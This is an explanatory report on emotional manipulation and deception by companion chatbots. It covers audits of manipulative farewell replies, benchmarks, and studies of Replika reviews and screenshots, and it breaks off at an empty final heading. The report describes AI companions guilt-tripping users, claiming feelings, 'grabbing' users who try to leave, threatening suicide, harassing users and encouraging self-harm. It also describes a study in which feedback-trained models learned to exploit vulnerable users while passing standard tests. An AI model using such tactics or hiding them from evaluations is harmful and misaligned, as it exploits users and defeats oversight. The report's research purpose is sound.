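# Detecting and Reporting Emotional Manipulation and Deception by Humanlike AI

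## What emotional manipulation by AI means and how harm from it could be shown

Humanlike AI is software that imitates human conversation, personality or feeling, whether or not it identifies itself as a machine. It includes companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer continuing friendship or romance with an AI character. General assistants such as ChatGPT fill the same role when people turn to them for comfort. Many users are young. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 52% of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month.

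Software that can comfort people can also exploit their guilt or leave them believing that it needs them. The company that runs it, outside researchers, doctors, regulators or a user's family might notice this. To report it, they need to know what counts as manipulation and what evidence would show that it harmed someone.

### Manipulation, deception and false intimacy

Emotional manipulation means influencing someone through guilt, fear, attachment or flattery in a way that bypasses or overrides their judgement. Emotional deception gives a user a false belief about the system's nature, feelings, needs or commitment to them. False intimacy is a relationship that seems mutual to the user because the system simulates care, memory or need.

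Suppose a woman named Mara has chatted with a companion character for an hour and types that she is leaving for dinner with her sister. The reply "Have a good evening, and tell me how it went" is warm and does not pressure her to stay. "You wanted to finish your job application tonight, and it closes at midnight" is persuasion, because it offers a reason she can check and reject. "Go, then. Everyone leaves me in the end" tries to make her feel guilty for leaving. "I'll lie awake until you're back" is deceptive, because the model does no computing between her messages. False intimacy would build up over months rather than in a single line, as the character asked about her sister by name and confided troubles of its own.

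Role-play makes manipulation harder to identify. If Mara had asked for a story about a jealous ghost, "Everyone leaves me in the end" would be a line in the fiction she requested. But her consent can lapse partway through. If she writes that she really does have to go, another plea from the ghost puts pressure on Mara herself. Telling these cases apart requires reading the earlier turns of the conversation as well as the message itself.

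Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account of the first kind, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Guilt trips fit this definition badly, because people call them manipulation even though the target usually knows what the other party wants.

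Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who notices the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Mara's case seems to fit neither description. She may recognise the guilt trip, resent it and stay another twenty minutes, although she could still leave. A definition for companion apps therefore has to cover open pressure as well as hidden influence. It also has to cover true statements, since a person can manipulate a nervous traveller by listing real plane crashes.

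*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphic design from anthropomorphism, and either can be a source of emotional deception. Anthropomorphic design means the humanlike features that the provider, the company offering the system, builds in, such as a name, a voice and first-person talk of feelings. Anthropomorphism means the user's attribution of human qualities to the system, which takes little encouragement. People credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, with an understanding that its mechanism did not justify. Freire and colleagues add that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. A "this is an AI" notice may therefore correct users' beliefs about what the system is without changing their belief that it cares.

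### How the behaviour arises

Knox and colleagues propose links from causes to traits of AI companions, and from those traits to harms. They analyse four traits at length and fourteen more briefly. One of the four is high attachment anxiety, which includes neediness, distress when the user goes offline and jealousy of other people. They suggest that its causes include training objectives that reward engagement, commercial incentives and training data with many depictions of jealous lovers, and that it could lead users to become dependent and withdraw from human company. These links are hypotheses that the team did not test. It collected traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept those that its members found plausibly harmful. An assessor can use the scheme as a list of specific connections to measure.

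The simplest cause of manipulation by AI is imitation. Language models learn from novels and internet forums in which people manipulate one another, and a suitable prompt can bring that behaviour out. Training on users' approval is a stronger cause, because it can reward manipulation that nobody asked for.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that training a model on user approval can produce targeted manipulation. They took a small open model that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and retrained it over several rounds on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use when that earned approval and claiming that failed travel bookings had gone through. Even when only 2% of the users in therapy-style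 chats were susceptible, with background text that hinted at gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, the model learned to recognise and exploit them while treating the others properly. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often showed little or no deterioration. The experiment does not show how often commercial training produces targeted manipulation, because the users were simulated and the model was weak by today's standards. Sycophancy, however, has reached the public, as in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

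Designing an app for engagement can have a similar effect without such training. A provider that compares two versions of an app and keeps the one with longer sessions selects for whatever made them longer, and its staff may never read the messages that had this effect. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility for recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies that raise profits.

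Memory and a persona give an AI system more ways to manipulate users emotionally. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) built a friendly character called Jessie that summarised what it had learned about the user after every ten messages and checked in after two minutes of silence. The researchers meant these features to make Jessie a better companion. An app that earns more the longer people stay could use the summaries to personalise a guilt trip and the check-ins to deliver it whenever the user went quiet.

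Designers can also build the behaviour in deliberately. Character.AI has hosted a character named "possessive boyfriend", and a provider could instruct a persona to resist farewells. Researchers have found popular apps that respond to goodbyes by trying to make users feel guilty, but the replies alone do not show whether anyone instructed the apps to do this.

### Does manipulation require intent?

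Most philosophers who work on manipulation think it requires intention, according to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), and algorithms do not seem to have intentions. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) notes that standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that often nobody behind a social media algorithm has one. It concludes that the wrong in such cases needs to be described as something other than manipulation.

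Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, the philosophers whose view the Cardiff article presents, would rather drop the requirement. They recognise that doing so could make the definition too broad. For example, a man three months sober might see a stranger who resembles a former partner and feel a sudden urge to drink. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but has not manipulated him. To exclude such cases, they add a condition that the behaviour must exist partly because it influences people in this way, which is not true of the stranger's face. A model's guilt-laden goodbye would also seem to fail this condition if the model merely copied it from romance novels, but would meet it if training had reinforced the line because users stayed. An investigator could determine which had happened only from the provider's training and product records.

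The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a position between these. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* argues that a website's design can serve a function that no individual intended and still influence people manipulatively. Klenk's criterion is indifference to whether the method shows people real reasons for doing what the influencer wants. A company that maximised session length and never asked why its users stayed would be a likely example.

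Carroll and colleagues instead try to define intent for machines, saying that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure this, but warn that a definition without intent could count a single random output as manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a more legal approach, proposing to impute intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Existing laws already differ on whether intent is necessary, since the United States requires it for market manipulation and the United Kingdom does not.

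An investigator can record the message Mara receives and test its effect without settling the dispute, because the message is the same whatever anyone meant by it. Intent becomes important when somebody has to assign blame or set a penalty, and the evidence for it is in design documents, the results of product experiments and complaints that the company received.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

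An accusation that a companion app harmed someone usually combines four claims: the system behaved in a certain way, that behaviour changed what the user did, the user suffered harm, and the system caused that harm. There can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost none for the others.

Behaviour is the easiest to establish. Testers can open scripted accounts, say goodbye several hundred times and count the manipulative replies. But given the 2% result, a tester who poses as a confident, independent user cannot assume that a vulnerable user would get the same replies. A chat log, the stored record of a user's conversation, shows what a real user received, but it covers only one person. Nobody can rerun the conversation unless the log also records the model version and the character's hidden instructions.

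Showing that the behaviour changed what the user did requires a comparison. If Mara stays for twenty minutes after the guilt trip, her log gives the order of events, but she might have stayed anyway. An experiment that randomly gives some users the guilt trip and others a plain goodbye can show whether the guilt trip makes users in general stay longer. Providers can readily run one because they can vary the replies on their own product. A positive result would not establish harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and most people think it can be wrong even then, so a regulator concerned with autonomy might have reason to act even without proof of harm.

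Evidence of harm has to come mostly from the user's life. Relational harm, meaning an adverse consequence of the relationship with the AI, can be distress, isolation or damage to human relationships. Clinical assessment gives direct evidence of it, as do established questionnaires that the user answers more than once. Hours of use alone don't establish whether someone has been harmed. Emotional reliance, or turning to an AI for emotional support, is not harmful in itself, but it becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. An assessment after a single conversation could miss harm that builds up over time. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of scrolling through a feed, where losing one afternoon is trivial but losing years is not.

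Causation is the hardest of the four. Knox and colleagues compare a user's situation with two imagined ones, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The user is harmed if they are worse off than in at least one of these. In practice, that calls for comparing the app's users with people who do not use it and with people who use a gentler version. The gentler version sets the stricter standard for a provider, because an app could leave lonely people better off than having nothing and still count as harmful if a version without the guilt trips would have served them better.

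Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, a careful study without such groups, and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who sustained more intense use reported lower well-being, and less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The analysis adjusted for initial well-being, which weakens the objection that unhappy people simply use the app more. But chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at follow-up were all measured in the same survey, so people who lost friends during the year and then turned to the app would produce the same pattern. The estimated link through in-person contact was also small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of use.

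A single death or breakdown has no comparison group, so doctors and courts have to reason from the timing, the person's earlier history and the log.

### What companions do for people

The best evidence of benefit also comes from studies with comparison groups. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people spent fifteen minutes either talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by similar amounts after talking to the chatbot and the stranger, did not change significantly after YouTube, and rose after doing nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a stranger. A larger experiment, with 1,381 participants, suggested that a companion chatbot reduces loneliness by making people feel heard. The companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.1 for an assistant built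 on the same model but instructed to show no emotion. Ratings of feeling heard were 71 for the companion and 25 for the assistant, and this difference accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational competence did.

It is less clear whether the relief lasts. When De Freitas and colleagues ran daily sessions for a week, loneliness dropped after each one, but the gradual decline over the week also occurred in a control group that only filled in questionnaires. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia. Chatting with a supportive bot eased negative mood, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The researchers caution that the trial did not show that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people,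 such as the elderly, might gain more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people that found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Most likely, companions reliably make people feel better for a while, but nobody has yet shown them to be a lasting cure for loneliness.

Some of the reported benefits are much larger. *AI Companionship I* (Shaqeel, 2025) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, thirty of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so an assessor who discounts a story of harm for that reason should discount this one too, without ignoring either. The benefits also limit what a remedy can do, because the simulated care that makes people feel heard is also used to create false intimacy, and the assistant without it did little for loneliness.

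### Sensitivity, specificity and base rates

Providers cannot have people read millions of conversations, so they rely on a classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that labels each conversation as showing a behaviour or not. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. The reliability of a flag depends on both and on the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is among all the conversations checked.

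If 1 in 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag about 900 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless ones, or 1% of the harmless total.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

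Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. The rate is low because harmful conversations are rare, not because the classifier is bad. Wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless conversations produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 1 conversation in 100 were harmful, the same classifier would be right about 48% of the time, which is a reason to use it on conversations that users have already complained about. An 8% hit rate may be tolerable if a flag only brings up a helpline number, but it is far too low for suspending accounts or calling the police.

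False flags also distort published statistics. A provider that reported its share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would give a figure of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true 0.1%. It can correct the figure by subtracting the false-flag rate and dividing by the difference between sensitivity and the false-flag rate: (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false-flag rate changes the corrected figure a lot. If the false-flag rate were 1.05% instead of 1%, the same 10,890 flags would imply about 440 harmful conversations instead of 1,000.

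## Testing companion apps from outside: what they say when users leave

A person who types "I'm heading off now" has told the app what they want, so any pressure to stay goes against a stated wish. Goodbyes are therefore a good place for outsiders to look for emotional manipulation. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six popular companion apps respond to them, then ran experiments to find out whether those replies keep people talking. They needed no internal data from the companies. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises the project.

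Many users leave without saying goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, and that more than half did on some apps after longer conversations. The results below therefore describe only how apps respond to goodbyes.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. It opened with a question or a casual remark, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list. The researchers recorded the companion's next reply and collected 200 such replies from each app. They used new accounts or fresh conversations so that the app could not draw on earlier ones. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which host many characters, they picked at random from the popular ones on the screen.

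Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The most common, in 34% of manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it, which the researchers call emotional neglect. In 20%, it pressed the user with questions, and 16% used what the researchers call fear of missing out, offering a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user had not seen. In 13%, the character restrained the user, for example by grabbing an arm, and 3% carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

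| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's overall rate of 37.4% comes from 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the first five apps. It leaves out Flourish, a mental-wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which the researchers included as a contrast because they expected it not to manipulate. Counting all 1,200 replies gives 31%. Both figures weight every app equally regardless of its number of users, so neither is the probability that a typical user's goodbye gets a manipulative reply. The rates for single apps are also approximate because each is based on only 200 replies. PolyBuzz's 59% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and Flourish's true rate could be as high as about 1.5%,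 even though none of its sampled replies were manipulative.

Early press coverage gave a higher figure. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* reported manipulation in 43% of 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user, and only the apps' replies were real. The table suggests that the 43% left out Chai and Flourish, since the other four apps produced 347 manipulative replies out of 800, or 43.4%. If so, the figure fell because the researchers added Chai to the average, not because the apps had changed. The match could still be a coincidence, since relabelling some replies would also have changed the total.

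How much manipulation the audit found depends more on which labels count as manipulation than on which average is used. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the categories consistently but not that every category is manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to manipulate anyone. Emotional neglect and restraint are harder to excuse, and by the study's percentages they appeared in at most 129 of the 1,000 replies. A regulator that wanted an uncontroversial figure could start with those two categories. However, participants in a later experiment rated examples of all five tactics they were shown as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, which is some evidence for the broader count.

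### Whether the replies keep people talking

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants then chose and sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies: a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

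| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out ("one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies increased all three measures. The Harvard Gazette's "up to 14-fold" refers to the first reply, in which Jessie told people it wanted to say one more thing before they left. The multiple is so large partly because the control group wrote almost nothing. This reply produced about three extra messages and kept people for another 82 seconds. The Harvard Gazette also reported that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test one of them, ignoring the goodbye.

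Participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" hook. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any reply. The researchers had expected little guilt in a one-off chat with a stranger, so the result doesn't rule out a role for guilt when someone has confided in the same companion for months. Participants gave these ratings after the chat, so the ratings are weaker evidence of why people stayed than the random assignment is that the replies had an effect.

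The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, fifty for each type of manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% were polite about it, and a few offered to come back later. About 31% continued out of curiosity, and 15% objected to Jessie's behaviour, most often after the restraint message. Much of what the experiment counted as engagement was therefore people trying to leave without being rude, which a company that tracked only session length would record as a success.

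The experiment shows how these replies compare with a simple goodbye, but it can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of leaving the conversation open. The control reply closed the conversation, while the other five invited an answer. An innocent question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might also have kept some people for another minute.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, varied how long participants chatted before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" hook worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on participants getting to know the companion. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. Because the researchers assigned the hook at random, this result is better evidence for the role of curiosity than the first experiment's statistical analysis.

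The last experiment tested how such tactics could hurt the company. Its 1,137 participants read a goodbye exchange with a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. After the "one more thing" hook, the tactic that held people longest, it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that customer complaints are unlikely to make companies drop the hook.

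De Freitas told Laura Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are not very good at recognizing the hook as manipulation. But in the last experiment, participants who were asked directly rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the manipulation but not held it against the company. Harvard VPAL adds that people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity when they perceive manipulative intent, so a warning about the tactic might protect some users.

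### What the study proves

The audit is strong evidence that the apps behaved this way, and the experiments are strong evidence that such replies influence people for a minute or two. Neither measured harm. An extra 82 seconds is trivial on its own, and no one followed the participants to see whether repeated pleas made them lonelier or more dependent. Staying longer in a conversation is also different from forming a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a follow-up four weeks after the 21-day trial ended found word games more habit-forming than the AI companion.

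The simulated users may have raised the rates. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions and encourage detailed replies, then made it leave abruptly after four exchanges. A companion might answer "You're leaving already?" more often to such a user than to someone who was winding the conversation down. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that language models playing users differ noticeably from real users and are often too wordy and polite. However, the short chats could have lowered the rates, because a companion with months of stored memories would have more material for a personal plea. The audit cannot show which effect was larger.

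The differences between apps are also hard to interpret because users create the characters on Character.AI. A jealous character's "No, you're not going" may come from its creator's description rather than from anything the company wrote, and another sample of popular characters might have given a different rate. The provider still decides which characters to host and promote, so user authorship affects who is to blame more than whether the person chatting was manipulated.

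The figures are also old. The first experiment reused replies from the audit and took place on 24 May 2025, so the audit reflects the apps as they were in spring 2025 or earlier. Providers can quickly replace a model or rewrite its instructions, so a rate measured then is weak evidence of how the same app behaves in December 2026.

No direct replication of the audit seems to have appeared. The closest independent support comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), an interview study of 16 people with current or past romantic relationships with AI companions, all aged 18 to 25 at the time of the relationship. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited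 partly from people who had already posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this behavior is. But it shows that companions also resist users' attempts to leave in long relationships with real people, which the audit could not test. Neither the Harvard Gazette's article nor Karpas's interview includes a response from the companies.

### From one audit to standard test sets

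Auditing each app this way takes a lot of work. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the answers, let testers compare many models and repeat the comparison after each release. Most benchmarks test the underlying language models, not the companion apps built on them.

An early example is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which sent 660 prompts to 14 models and used three language models, including some of those under test, to judge the answers for six kinds of manipulative or harmful design. The average rate was 48%, but it was 77% for "user retention", defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. The team wrote the prompts to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts about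 companionship and distinguished replies that reinforce it from those that maintain boundaries. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested.

Both tests score the answer to a single prompt, so they don't measure how a relationship develops. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) instead had a model play the user in five-turn conversations, and used three judge models to label humanlike behaviours in the tested model's messages. It also had 1,101 people talk to either a more humanlike or a less humanlike system, to check whether these behaviours corresponded to people's impressions of the system. Few later tests of this kind include such a check.

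*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most useful of the 2026 tests for this purpose. The researchers filtered 3.2 million messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for ones that had led a model to break one of nine rules. Among other things, the rules forbid claiming feelings, flattering the user, posing as a replacement for human relationships and using hooks to prolong the conversation. The researchers also added reworded versions of other messages, which gave 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks.

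Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok-4.7 did best, breaking the rule in 13.8% of checks. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra followed with 19.2%, and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 had 28.6%. Grok-3, which came only 19 months before Grok-4.7, broke the rule in 67.3% of checks, so a provider can reduce this behaviour quickly. Despite having the best averages, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra still had a serious weakness. When users treated the system as a real person, Grok-4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53% of the relevant checks, and GPT-6-Astra failed in 59%.

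Huang and colleagues also withheld 229 conversations of two to five turns so that developers could not train their models on them. In these conversations, Grok-4.7 broke the rule in 20.1% of checks and GPT-6-Astra in 24.0%. The rates were higher than in the first test partly because each check covered several replies. The models ranked similarly in both tests, but Claude-Opus-4.6 came sixth on opening messages and fourteenth on the longer conversations, so a buyer or regulator who relied on the short test alone would have misjudged it.

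Violations are far more common in this test than in everyday use because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had made older models misbehave, so none of these percentages is a base rate. They also state that a violation is behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm. The judge, Claude-Opus-4.6, was also one of the models under test, but judge models from two other companies produced nearly the same ranking.

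Their longer conversations contain real users' messages, which makes them more realistic than GPT-4o's small talk. But these messages are fixed, so if the tested model begs the user to stay, the next message will be the same regardless. Simulated users can react, and several newer tests try to make them more convincing. In the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user has a persona, writes briefly, reveals personal matters gradually and plans each message around the model's last reply. Five of the project's own experts rated its realism. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) provides a firmer standard, 1,000 real dialogues to compare simulated ones with. However, these dialogues are about completing tasks, and people who want company may write differently.

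*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios and scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies, with a maximum total of 150. Four models (Gemini-3.1-pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged above 30. But each tested model had received a "pressure prompt", an instruction that set its main objective and that the simulated user could not see. The scores therefore measure how models behave when given such an objective, not their default rates. This is relevant to companion apps whose providers give the model an objective in the same way. Emotional blackmail was the strategy most closely associated with the simulated user giving in, but GPT-4o both played that user and judged the conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond.

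To learn how manipulative replies affect people, testers need to follow the count of such replies with an experiment, as De Freitas and his co-authors did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, did this on a larger scale, with nine experiments and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It measured separately how often a model used manipulative cues and how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed compared with people who only read information cards. Its topics were public policy, finance and health. No equally large study yet exists for companionship.

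### What an outside tester cannot see

Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private system prompts that providers add to their chatbots, and anyone who audits a companion app faces the same obstacle. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewells they found came from the developers' prompts, from fine-tuning or from optimisation for engagement, and whether the designers knew about them. Testers also can't see how many users receive such replies, or whether lonely users and teenagers receive more of them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluates companion apps' design and features as a whole, but also from outside.

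Researchers can use chats donated by users to recover part of the information that outside tests miss, and the provider holds nearly all of it. An outside test is most useful for giving a company or regulator a reason to investigate. The tester should record the date, the app version, the character, the user age given for the account and the complete conversation, and should report the harmless replies along with the manipulative ones. The company could then rerun the conversations while viewing the app's hidden instructions, and search its logs for similar replies. A regulator would first have to obtain the instructions and logs, and then decide whether the replies broke any law.

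## Learning from users' own records: Replika and Character.AI chats

An outside test shows what an app says to an invented user. To learn what it has said to real users without the provider's help, researchers have to start from what users publish or keep: app store reviews, screenshots on forums, and chat histories that people donate. A review contains almost none of the conversation, a screenshot contains a few lines, and a chat history contains most of it. The samples get smaller as the records get more complete, from more than 150,000 reviews of Replika to usable chats donated by 110 adults.

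### Reviews of Replika

For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human annotators read these and rejected 240, leaving 800.

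Drexel University's announcement, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, reported shares of these complaints as shares of users. For example, it said that 22% of users had experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries, when the figure was 177 of the 800 complaints. The 800 are about 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected. Some complaints are also missing from the count. To save money, the team left out reviews longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), which were the most likely to describe an incident in detail. Apart from a test sample of 500, nobody checked the roughly 34,000 reviews that GPT-3.5 did not select.

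Reviews are more useful for showing when a problem grew. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. They peaked at just under 3% of reviews in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. They fell after it restricted sexual features in early 2023, under pressure from the press and Italy's data protection authority. Other things changed in those months, so the timing does not prove that the selfies caused the harassment, but an investigator can use it to identify which product decisions to ask about.

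In 93 of the reviews, users described what looked like a sales tactic. The chatbot flirted or sent a blurred picture, and the app then asked for a subscription. One reviewer received such an offer at the seventh message, and the reason given was that the character had missed them. A request for payment right after a show of affection is better evidence of design than the affection alone, because the company had to build the payment screen.

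In another 85 reviews, users said the advances continued after they had voted down the messages, typed "stop" or set the character to be a friend or a brother. These users had already reported the problem in the ways the app offered, so their reviews are also evidence of how well its reporting channel works.

A review is not proof of what the chatbot wrote, and 317 of the 800 were too vague to classify further. Some reviewers believed that employees were watching them through the camera or typing the chatbot's messages. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot probably made such claims up. If so, these reviews are poor evidence of spying but fairly good evidence of deception, since the users came away with a false belief about what they were talking to.

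### Screenshots posted on Reddit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, examined 35,390 excerpts of Replika's messages, taken from screenshots that 10,149 users posted on Reddit's Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. These excerpts are separate from the 35,105 negative reviews. The researchers extracted the text with software and paired each excerpt with the user's post, which often showed how the person had reacted.

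Two coders read 2,000 excerpts chosen at random and found harmful behaviour by Replika in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o then labelled the other 33,390. The published total is 10,371 harmful excerpts, or 29.3% of the collection. If that total includes the coders' 454, GPT-4o flagged 29.7% of the excerpts it labelled alone. That is too far above the coders' 22.7% to be chance, so GPT-4o probably applied the definitions more loosely. "Harmful" also covers behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not the user reported any.

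The published percentages for the six categories are percentages of the harmful instances. The last column below divides the same counts by all 35,390 excerpts.

| Category | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
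| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

Relational transgression means breaking the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. It includes manipulation (3.5% of harmful instances) and control (6.2%). In the study, "manipulation" covers only subtle influence, such as jealousy that makes a user feel guilty or a hint that the character would like a necklace from the in-app shop. Open pressure counts as control, as when Replika told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. A definition of emotional manipulation that includes open pressure would cover both categories, which together make up about 2.8% of all excerpts.

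The amount of emotional deception is harder to work out because the study does not count it separately. Replika's claims that it no longer felt like an AI are in the same category as factual errors, such as its claim that the French Open is a golf tournament.

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles an AI can play in a harmful exchange, depending on who starts it and how directly the AI takes part. Replika was a perpetrator when it insulted a user unprompted, and an instigator when it brought up drugs or self-harm and made them sound appealing. If the user raised the subject, Replika was a facilitator when it joined in or offered help, and an enabler when it approved or failed to object. For example, it was an enabler when it answered with an enthusiastic yes to a user who wrote of wanting to jump off a tall building.

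The researchers suggest using these roles to assign responsibility, with developers bearing the most when the AI is the perpetrator. Screenshots are weak evidence for this because the user chooses where they begin, so the message that provoked the reply may be missing. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave Replika imaginary guns or knives to see what it would do. A complete log would show who started the exchange.

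### Donated chat histories

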